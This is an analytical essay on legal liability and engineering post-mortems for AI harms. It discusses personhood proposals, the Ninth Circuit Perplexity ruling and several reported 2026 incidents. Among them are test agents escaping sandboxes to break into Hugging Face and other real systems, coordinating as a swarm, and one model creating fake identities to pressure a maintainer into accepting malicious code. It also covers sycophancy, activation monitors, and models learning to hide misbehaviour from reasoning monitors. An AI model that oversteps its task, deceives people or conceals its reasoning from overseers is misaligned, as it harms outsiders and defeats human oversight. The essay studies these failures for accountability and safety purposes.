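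That convenience is the best argument for the proposal, but insurance can provide it without creating a new kind of legal person. Most countries require drivers to buy insurance without making the car a legal person. The developer or the user would also have to pay the agent's premiums, so a penalty on the agent would reach humans anyway, though perhaps only up to the amount they had set aside. If the agent held $5,000 and caused $100,000 of damage, the victim would be $95,000 short unless somebody else was still liable.

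Bryson, who had argued that Tay was strictly Microsoft's responsibility, made a similar objection with the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accept that legislators could make a robot a legal person, because legal personhood is a useful fiction that can include some rights and duties without others. But they warn that people would use robots to shelter themselves from liability, and that a robot that cannot pay or be punished would leave its victims with no real remedy.

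This fear has a precedent in the International Tin Council. Governments set up the council to support the price of tin, and in 1985 it ran out of money, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 Britain's highest court held that the member states did not have to pay the council's debts, because it was a separate legal person.

Ordinary companies also shield their owners from liability, and most countries accept the drawbacks because this encourages investment. But a company has directors who can respond to a judgment by changing what the company does. With an electronic person, the developer would have to make those changes, and would have less reason to do so if the agent's fund had already paid the damages.

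More than 150 experts in robotics, AI and law signed an open letter in 2018 against giving robots legal status as "electronic persons", partly because they thought the idea rested on an overestimate of what robots could do. In October 2020 the European Parliament changed its mind and said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah ruled out holding AI itself responsible by passing laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny it personhood. The laws also deny personhood to animals and natural features such as rivers, so their sponsors may have been at least as worried about lawsuits on behalf of nature. A more specific bill, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would stop AI systems from owning property, running companies or marrying, and would place responsibility for the harm they cause on people such as their owners and developers.

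The Ohio bill addresses which person should pay when an AI causes harm, a question the shorter laws leave open. A rule that AI is not a person prevents the liability shield that Bryson and her colleagues feared, but it doesn't settle who is liable. In Hangzhou, the same rule helped the company avoid paying.

### Duties without personhood

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law could treat an AI agent as having duties, although the agent would not be a person, own anything or have rights. The paper is concerned with "AI henchmen". A gangster's human helper may refuse to commit a murder, if only because he is afraid of prison, but an agent that obeys its user in everything would not refuse. The paper therefore argues that developers should design agents that refuse to break important laws, above all when governments use them.

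This proposal doesn't require penalizing the agent. The duty is mainly a design standard, and the consequences fall on people who build or deploy an agent that doesn't meet it. For example, the government could refuse to buy the agent. The duty adds something to developers' ordinary duty to make lawful products, because it lets courts describe the agent's conduct as unlawful even if no human intended it, and then decide who should answer for it.

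Laws are often vague, which can make it hard to decide whether a model has broken one. Hacking a gym's booking system is clearly illegal, but it is harder to say whether advising half a dose of flea drops is careless. A developer might respond to that uncertainty by making its model refuse all questions about pets.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) goes further and recommends giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue. The argument is about future systems whose goals conflict with those of humans. Such a system has little reason to cooperate with people if they can switch it off at any time and it can keep nothing. If it could trade and keep the proceeds, it would have property it could lose. A fine could then be taken from that property and might deter it.

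Of these proposals, this one would most clearly penalize the AI. It assumes a system that has lasting goals and values what it owns, which is a lot to assume about a customer-service bot. It is also unclear what would own the money, since one model may be producing replies in a million conversations at once. A fine could apply to the model, to one running copy or to the product.

### Risky agents without intentions

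In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the people and organisations behind an AI should be responsible for what it does. They point out that many laws depend on what somebody intended, so companies could avoid those laws by using AI if it has no intentions and no human intended the particular act. They would therefore measure the AI's conduct against an objective standard, such as reasonable care or the foreseeable consequences of an action, and hold those people and organisations to it.

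They apply this to defamation. The actual malice requirement exists so that people are not frightened out of discussing public affairs. A program cannot be frightened, so they think a defective product is a better comparison. That approach would have helped Mark Walters, who could not show that anyone at OpenAI knew of the accusation against him. Their argument is weaker for the developer, because fear of large damages may lead a company to block its chatbot from discussing public figures at all. Readers would then lose accurate information along with the false.

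In the Australian case, the court would treat the hacking as something no careful agent would do. It would then ask whether the developer should have prevented it or whether the user's instructions were careless. Whoever was at fault would pay ordinary damages and could take more care next time. The essay's approach seems the most practical of the four, though it doesn't settle how to divide the damages between the developer and the user.

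### The retribution gap

After a serious harm, people often want somebody guilty to suffer for it, and compensation does not satisfy all of them. The Irish philosopher John Danaher argued in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) that this desire will be harder to satisfy as robots cause more harm. People will look for a culprit who deserves punishment, but the robot cannot deserve it because it lacks the necessary capacities. Its makers and users often won't deserve it either, if they neither intended the harm nor could have foreseen it. Strict liability can close the financial side of Matthias's responsibility gap, but it does not close the retribution gap, because paying without fault is not punishment.

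Danaher thought the gap could lead people to find scapegoats or lose confidence in the law. He also thought it might give an opportunity to people who want criminal justice to rely less on retribution.

Giving the public a model to punish would probably not help. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Lima, Cha and colleagues surveyed 3,559 people in two studies. Participants wanted to punish automated agents for harm but did not expect punishment to deter the agents or achieve retribution. They were also unwilling to let the agents own assets, without which the agents could not pay a fine.

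Danaher's argument is strongest when the harm is a real accident. It is weaker if the company carried on despite warnings, because recklessness can deserve punishment even when nobody wanted the harm.

### The July 2026 break-ins and the word "rogue"

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The models had escaped from a testing environment that had no direct internet access and taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

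Many reports used a stronger word, "rogue". The headline of Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributes the word to the company, but the article quotes a statement from Sam Altman that calls the event "a significant security incident". Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, likewise wrote that OpenAI had "blamed rogue AI models". The word does not appear in OpenAI's July post or in its longer post of 26 August.

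That second post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and as dangerous actions "that no human directed". The last phrase resembles the autonomous-AI defence, which AB 316 bars in Californian civil cases. But OpenAI also faulted its own response. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and conceded that in late May a team had noticed unauthorised messages between agents and forbidden internet access, and that early signals should have led to a faster response.

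Nine days after OpenAI's first post, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The models' exercise was to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. They had been told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the machines online.

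Anthropic called this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. It wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were "ours alone". The facts support much of Anthropic's description, although the company sells the model and so has an interest in blaming the test arrangements. The main exception is Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, which in all four runs continued its attack after identifying the target in its reasoning as a real system.

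### Whether the models did what they were told

The word *rogue* suggests an employee who has stopped working for his employer and is pursuing his own aims. Masnick objects in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) that the bots were "doing literally what they were asked to do", which was to reach a goal by any means. Kervin adds in *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem* (2026) that nobody had told OpenAI's models not to do it.

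This criticism fits the Anthropic incidents well, since the company had told its models to break into something and had misinformed them about where they were. It fits OpenAI's case only partly, because OpenAI's agents had to exploit a particular piece of software and stole solutions instead. Stealing solutions was a way to get a good score, but it wasn't what OpenAI had asked them to do. Cutting the agents off from the internet was also a kind of instruction, even if the prompt didn't repeat it.

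The critics are right about where the behaviour started, because OpenAI chose the goal and ran the test with reduced safeguards. But some of its agents then moved away from their tasks altogether. One agent wrote in its working notes, the text a model generates before it acts, that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary", meaning that it was now helping a group of agents. "It did what it was told" is therefore nearly as misleading as "rogue" as a description of this later behaviour.

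The notes also provide a rough test of *Law-Following AI*. One OpenAI agent called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and then continued with "Yet goal solution". An agent designed to put hacking law above its task would have stopped there, and some agents did stop. One wrote in its notes that the group's activity was "clearly unethical" and declined to join.

A legal duty not to hack real companies would have done less to restrain Anthropic's models, because a model can follow it only if it can tell which companies are real. Claude Mythos 5 generated a note that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems.

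A court that wanted to punish the model would also face the problem that some agents refused to take part. OpenAI's agents ran mostly on a single research model, so a penalty on it would apply equally to those that took part and those that refused. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted that model and restricted its researchers' access to it, which is about as close to imprisonment as a model can come, but nobody seems to have regarded this as a punishment. The loss fell on OpenAI, which could no longer use a model it had paid to train, and if the measure deterred anyone, it deterred the company's staff.

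### The Ninth Circuit on who "accesses" a computer

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, an American federal appeals court, decided who is acting when an AI agent uses a website. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can find and buy things on Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, while the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products off Amazon. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it, and in March a lower court ordered Perplexity to stay away.

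The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The appeals court held that "whoever" means a person and that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The user was the person who accessed Amazon, so Perplexity had probably not broken the hacking law, and the court lifted the order. According to Stockopedia, one judge asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The court avoided that question in its ruling, since a tool needs no intent if a person is using it. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the decision in place on 10 September.

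The judges wrote that they were not creating general rules for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in *tort*, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. The result might also have been different if Perplexity had built its product so that its own servers contacted Amazon.

Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users. The answer is probably harmless for someone buying toilet paper. But an American court that applied the same reasoning to the fitness class might find that the user had entered the booking system, although he knew less about the agent's methods than anyone at the developer. He could respond that he never intended to enter it. Ruling out the model as a responsible party can therefore leave the user to take the blame as the nearest human, much as in Elish's crumple zones.

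The July break-ins involved no outside user. OpenAI and Anthropic had started the tests themselves, so if a person accessed those systems, it was presumably the company or its staff. The requirement of intent would then be hard to meet. Masnick recalls Robert Morris, who was convicted over a program that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988. Morris had not meant to do so much damage, but he had meant his program to enter other people's computers, and the appeals court held that this intent was enough. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic wanted their models to enter other people's computers.

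Former prosecutors and officials disagree about how much this protects the companies. In Tucker (2026), *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Kiran Raj, formerly of the Justice Department, doubts that anyone could attribute an agent's intention to a company. Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor, thinks prosecutors could act against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". Recklessness would be easier to show than intent, particularly after the warnings OpenAI missed in May, but the Act's provision on reckless damage still requires someone to have intentionally accessed the computer. If Raj is right, this is close to Danaher's retribution gap, because the tool is not a person and the people involved did not intend what it did.

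Civil law is less demanding. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could. Ayres and Balkin would presumably approve, since the comparison doesn't depend on what the tiger intended. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted a way to hold companies accountable but said that his own company would not sue for the time being, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). By the end of September, however, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

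### How officials responded

The word "rogue" does not seem to have drawn officials' attention away from the companies, since most officials wrote to the companies rather than asking mainly about the models. On 10 August, a group of 29 members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI how it monitored its agents during tests, and 22 asked Anthropic about its safety protocols, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026).

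Two senators described the models' behaviour as "rogue" and treated it as evidence against OpenAI. Josh Hawley opened an investigation with a letter dated 9 September that referred to "AI models going rogue", as IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports. He also called OpenAI "reckless" for not taking more drastic action once its researchers knew what the agents were doing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On the same date, Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman about the agents' "rogue operations" and about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures.

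The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would also hold companies responsible rather than models. It would let the government order a company to shut down, suspend or slow a dangerous model (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action*, 2026). Companies would have to pay penalties of up to $20 million a day for violations.

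FBI director Kash Patel is the clearest counterexample. When Hawley questioned him in September, Patel said that the bureau should pursue people who created "these models that are going rogue" with the intent to commit a crime. He did not want to punish people who had lawfully created something that a criminal later changed. That standard would not cover OpenAI and Anthropic, and his example does not match what happened, because no criminal had altered their models. Still, criminal law's requirement of intent could by itself explain his answer, regardless of his use of the word "rogue". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that he opposed exempting AI laboratories from liability.

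Regulators have also focused on the companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, so the inquiry is wider than the break-ins. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

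By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the companies as early as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such tests because the AI Act exempts research. That exemption would protect the companies because the harm started in a test, whether or not anyone called the models rogue.

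None of this shows what officials would have done if the press had written about a failure of containment instead. Reports of an escaped machine may even have increased the pressure on the companies, since they attract more attention than reports of a badly configured test. Anthropic described its incidents more modestly and still received the letters, the subpoena and the Commission's questions.

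The word "rogue" may have had more influence on which remedies politicians discuss. Hawley's investigation covers the "existential risk" of new AI products as well as the break-in, and Senator Bernie Sanders was reportedly planning a bill to pause AI development. Neither would be an obvious response to Anthropic's case, where somebody needed to check whether a test machine was online. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that the break-ins disclosed that summer, including one at the UK's AI Security Institute, had different causes, and that treating them alike will lead to the wrong fixes.

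## Whether blaming the model helps engineers fix it

Blaming the model can help engineers decide what to change by identifying a tendency they can measure. If a developer reports that its new model agrees with users' false statements 30 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent for the old one, others can repeat the test, look for a cause and check whether a repair lowers the figure. But a company can also blame the model to end an inquiry, by announcing that the model behaved unexpectedly and is now switched off. Nobody then learns where the tendency came from or why the company released a model that had it.

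### The steps of a post-mortem

A *post-mortem* is a written investigation, after a failure, of what caused it and what will change. The engineers reproduce the failure, locate the layer of the system that caused it, change that layer and test whether the failure comes back. For a chatbot, the layers include:

- the training data
- the reward, which is the score that training pushes the model to raise
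- the system prompt
- the product's limits, such as the maximum length of a chat or access to the internet
- the monitoring
- the decision to release

Suppose the pet-shop chain's engineers ask its chatbot about the flea drops 200 times, because a single try might produce a correct answer by chance. The chatbot wrongly recommends half a dose in 14 replies, or 7 per cent. They then change one thing at a time. When they add the missing warning about cats to the product sheet, the bad replies fall to 2. When they instead remove the instruction to keep customers on the site, 13 remain, which is no real difference. The missing warning was therefore the main cause, and the chain can correct the product sheet in an afternoon. The last two bad replies probably need a change to the filter or the training, which only the developer can make.

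If the developer repairs its filter and 200 more tries produce no bad replies, the true rate of bad replies could still be above zero. If it were 1.5 per cent, 200 good replies in a row would happen about one time in twenty (0.985<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.05), so the engineers can say only that the rate is probably below 1.5 per cent. If 10,000 customers a year ask the question, up to 150 could still get a dangerous reply.

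None of these tests shows why the chain released its chatbot without trying the question even once. Somebody has to interview staff and read the records to find that out.

### OpenAI's two accounts of a flattering update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That order makes sense because a company can rewrite a prompt in minutes, while replacing the model for hundreds of millions of users takes longer and retraining it takes longer still.

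OpenAI's first explanation, a short post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, to training that had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The post did not mention any pre-release doubts. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin", but thought it notable that OpenAI had published anything about a fault in a chatbot's personality.

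OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a much fuller account. It explained that training combines several reward signals, and that the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. An honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.2 to 6.6. If it counts for only 60 per cent, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.4, and training makes flattery more likely even if nobody wants a flattering model. The flattering reply starts to win when the main signal's weight falls below about 71 per cent, and an engineer who doesn't measure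 flattery will not notice the change.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its pre-release checks. Its other tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. But some of its expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the figures over the testers and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

The two posts are consistent with each other, but they lead to different repairs. A reader of the first would expect OpenAI to give less weight to users' ratings. That would be sensible, but strange behaviour with another cause could still have passed the same review. In the second, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the figures looked good, and would add sycophancy to its tests. The account of the training was accurate, but stopping there would have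 hidden the decision to launch, which mattered most.

Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's longer post to a good post-mortem of a service outage, but the post is weaker in some respects. An outage is visible to everyone, and engineers can report how long it lasted. OpenAI gave no figures for how often the old and new versions flattered people. It called its account of the cause an "early assessment" and said that each of several changes "may have played a part". Restoring the old version showed that the update was at fault, but not which part of it. Removing one change at a time, as xAI said its engineers had done with Grok's instructions, would have been better evidence. The restored version probably had some of the problem too, since OpenAI wrote that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

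### Measuring a shift of character inside a model

A tester's sense that a model is slightly off is hard to weigh against good scores. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, describes a way to turn that impression into a number.

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the method uses them. Researchers start with a description of a trait, such as sycophancy. They collect the activations when the model shows the trait and when it does not, average each group, and subtract one average from the other:

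persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

With only two numbers instead of thousands, the average activations might be (5, 2) with the trait and (2, −2) without it. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so the direction of the trait is (0.6, 0.8). If the model's average activations are (1, 1) before an update, its score along that direction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. If they are (2, 3) afterwards, the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. Engineers can therefore detect that the model has moved 2.2 units towards sycophancy before any user complains.

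*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues showed that such vectors predict how a model's character shifts when developers *fine-tune* it (train it further on a narrow task). *Concept Influence* (2026) notes that the vectors can also identify the training data that will cause a trait. An engineer can then remove that data before training, which makes the method useful for locating the layer at fault.

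Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on a larger scale in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They tracked seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, while fine-tuning four fairly small models on data that was in some cases harmful, such as risky financial advice. They counted a version of a model as dangerous if more than 6 per cent of its scored answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Their monitor used only activations and was tested on training datasets that were new to it. It missed about 4 of 217 dangerous versions and raised a false alarm for about 5 of 251 safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous training runs, it gave a warning by the time the model's answers became dangerous.

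These are good results, but the monitor had to be fitted to each model and may need fitting again when the training method changes. A single measurement can also miss differences in behaviour. Two versions of one model had moved equally far along the main direction, yet 4 per cent of one version's answers were misaligned, compared with 29 per cent of the other's. The monitor could distinguish the two versions only by using all seven traits.

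A model's character can shift within one conversation too. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) had three open models play hundreds of characters and found a direction in their activations that separates the usual helpful assistant from the rest. Coding questions kept the models near the assistant, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. In a simulated conversation with a distressed user, one model drifted so far that it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Limiting how far the activations could move along this direction reduced such replies without making the models less capable.

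That finding fits Bing's "Sydney" conversations quite well, although Lu and colleagues did not test Bing's model. Microsoft addressed the same problem from outside the model by limiting the length of chats. A limit inside the model would have been more precise, but Microsoft would have needed access to the activations of a model that OpenAI had built. Most deployers lack such access, so the developer usually has to act on a finding of this kind.

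### Repairs with side effects

Changing one tendency can disturb another. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) studied a repair in which engineers add a trait's persona vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, which makes the training less likely to build the trait into the model. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged either sycophancy or invented facts, and checked how the repair affected the models' refusal of harmful requests.

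The repair meant to stop one model from inventing facts cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent, although the model still showed the trait at a level of 77.3 per cent. In another model, the repair against sycophancy raised that share from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent. General knowledge scores hardly moved, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed both changes. Each figure comes from a single run, and the smaller ones could be noise. Still, it seems wise to test a repaired model for other faults as well as the one that prompted the repair.

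Tests for recurrence can also miss a fault because of how engineers set up the model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, took a small model that can write out its reasoning before it answers and fine-tuned it on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The model's answers looked normal with reasoning switched on, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. When reasoning was switched off, its answers became steadily worse as the harmful share grew, and its activations had been shifting throughout. Many businesses shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a developer that tests only the default setting may declare a fault repaired and then have it reappear on a customer's website.

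Kaplan adds that asking the model whether it has changed doesn't help, because the answer comes from the same parameters that may have changed. He also recommends first comparing an unchanged model with itself. Any difference in that comparison is noise, and a repair has to produce a larger one.

### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of the runs. The worst actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer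 into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

This incident differed from the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the same month, because AISI had connected the agents to the internet on purpose. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure what the models could do. AISI was in effect the deployer and Anthropic the developer, and each had reasons to emphasise the other's part.

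In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", which directed attention to the test. AISI admitted that its own design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", but also described the behaviour as new and possibly deceptive.

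Comparing the models gives a rough way to separate the two causes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the five other models did so in none of 44. All seven models could reach the internet, so the open connection made the attacks possible but does not explain why nearly all of them came from one model. The comparison is imperfect because the runs may have differed in difficulty.

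*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI then replayed the worst run in a simulation. In the original run, the model had treated the maintainer as a simulated character in its reasoning. The investigators edited the agent's summary of its work so far, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

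AISI admitted that it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The replays suggest that such an instruction would have helped a great deal but would not have been enough. The instruction might work better or worse in practice, because the investigators put it in a summary alongside 16 other clues rather than in the original task.

The investigators also asked the model about the attack. When they had added about four of the clues, Mythos 5 said more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it kept attacking when they let it resume the task. So an engineer who tested a fix only by asking the model questions would have passed a model that still attacked.

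When the investigators asked the model whether the maintainer was real, many of its reasons for saying no were invalid. In 90 per cent of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files in their projects. The invalid reasons all favoured the conclusion that allowed the task to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly. They couldn't test this because, unlike Anthropic, they had no detailed information about how the model was trained.

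AISI and Anthropic had different things to repair:

| Layer | What the investigations found | Repair | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Mythos 5 often attacked despite evidence that its target was real | Unclear; later Claude models attacked less | Anthropic |
| Task prompt | In some runs, AISI's mistake made the task look impossible within the rules | Checks that each task has a permitted solution | AISI |
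| Internet access | AISI granted it by default | Staff must justify access, with finer controls on it | AISI |
| Monitoring | General security software noticed unusual traffic after the fact | Monitoring that can block actions as they happen | AISI |
| Decision to run the test | AISI did not reconsider the risk soon enough as models improved | Design tests on the assumption that a model may exceed its task | AISI |

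It is not yet certain that the training has improved. In 100 new simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. Its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent, and the newer Opus 5.5 never did. But the two newer models also noted much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 per cent of runs. They may behave well partly because they recognise the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about how to explain the improvement.

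According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI included the model in its later simulations, but testing before the release would have been more useful because Anthropic could still have acted on a bad result.

### When naming the model led to a better repair

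Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" while running a test with the safety filters off. The headline of Arghire (2026), *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, made the model the subject. Both descriptions are fair, but each leads to only half of the fix. If AISI had treated the incident purely as its own accident, it would have restricted internet access but left other organisations using a model that tends to ignore real-world harm. If Anthropic had treated it purely as a fault in Mythos 5 and retrained the model, AISI's next test of another company's model would have had the same internet access.

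The statement "Mythos 5 was more likely to attack than other models under similar conditions" was worth making because it is based on a comparison, other people can check it, and it identifies a behavior Anthropic can change. It also serves as a warning to other users of the model. OpenAI needed a similar statement about the flattering version of GPT-4o before releasing it, but had no test that could produce one.

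A company that rules out the model, for example by blaming only the prompt, may overlook a needed fix, just as it may when it blames only the model. xAI took that risk when it ruled out the underlying model as a cause of Grok's praise of Hitler.

AISI (2026) has since said that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. That seems like the right rule for deployers in general. The pet-shop chain should correct its product sheet even if the developer promises a better model next month.

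### Inquiry without personal blame

Safety engineers have argued for decades that investigators learn more when they do not set out to punish anyone. The people who know most about a failure are often those who contributed to it, and they will say less if their answers could get them fired. International rules on air accidents make prevention the sole purpose of an investigation and exclude apportioning blame or liability, which courts can still do separately.

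In 1996 the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson published a well-known study of drug errors in eight hospital units. She had expected better-led teams to make fewer errors, but they recorded more, probably because nurses in those units felt safe enough to report mistakes. This supports the claim that fear of blame suppresses information. It does not show that open units harm fewer patients, since nobody could count the errors that staff in other units did not report.

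Blaming a model can lead to concealment, even though it spares the staff and a model has no job to lose. Kaplan describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model in training whenever another model caught signs of misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The penalised model learned to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked innocent. Developers who train against a symptom can lose the evidence they would need for the next post-mortem.

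The main objection to blame-free inquiry is that it can shield management from blame. OpenAI wrote that "we decided to launch the model", and AISI that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Neither identified whose decision it was. Leaving out names is a reasonable way to protect a junior engineer, but it would also protect an executive who overruled the testers to meet a deadline, and readers cannot tell whether that happened.

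Companies could solve most of this by naming the role rather than the person in a post-mortem. They could state which manager had to approve the release, what that manager had read, who had objected and what must now happen before anyone can overrule such an objection. OpenAI's post covers the objection and the new rule but leaves out the manager. xAI's May 2025 statement about an unnamed employee also left out the managers.

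Companies also have a legal reason to be vague. The court in Hamm treated the clinic's repairs as evidence that it could have prevented its chatbot's false claims. American courts generally do not accept later repairs as proof of negligence, but an admission like "the wrong call" may not be protected in the same way. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing that admission anyway.

### What the AI Incident Database records

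A single post-mortem cannot show whether a type of failure is common. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, is meant to help. It groups news stories and other reports under one entry for each incident. Each entry lists who allegedly developed the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed.

*Incident 1633*, the AI Incident Database's entry on the AISI case, names Anthropic and OpenAI as developers and AISI as the deployer, and lists the models separately as "implicated" systems. This format is useful because it allows for more than one responsible party and doesn't let the model be named in place of a company. Researchers could use these fields to check, for example, whether one developer's models cause similar trouble for many different deployers. If they do, the fault is more likely to be in the model than in any one deployer's settings.

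The fields record allegations rather than findings. The entry says that the AI system "harmed" software developers and GitHub users, but its description says that no real-world harm was identified. It gives the date as 26 July, but AISI's report says the behaviour began on 25 July. It also lists GitHub as an implicated AI system, although GitHub is the code-sharing website where the agents acted. Any volunteer or editor makes small errors like these when filling in a form, but they would matter to somebody counting incidents by computer.

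The counts are a poor measure of risk. The entry for AISI has four reports, and the one for a robot that killed a worker at a German Volkswagen plant more than a decade ago has 27. These numbers partly reflect how interested the press was and how long it has had to write. The database also doesn't record how many conversations each chatbot has without trouble. If one company's chatbot has 50 entries and another's has 5, the first may be ten times as dangerous, have ten times as many users, or simply be more famous.

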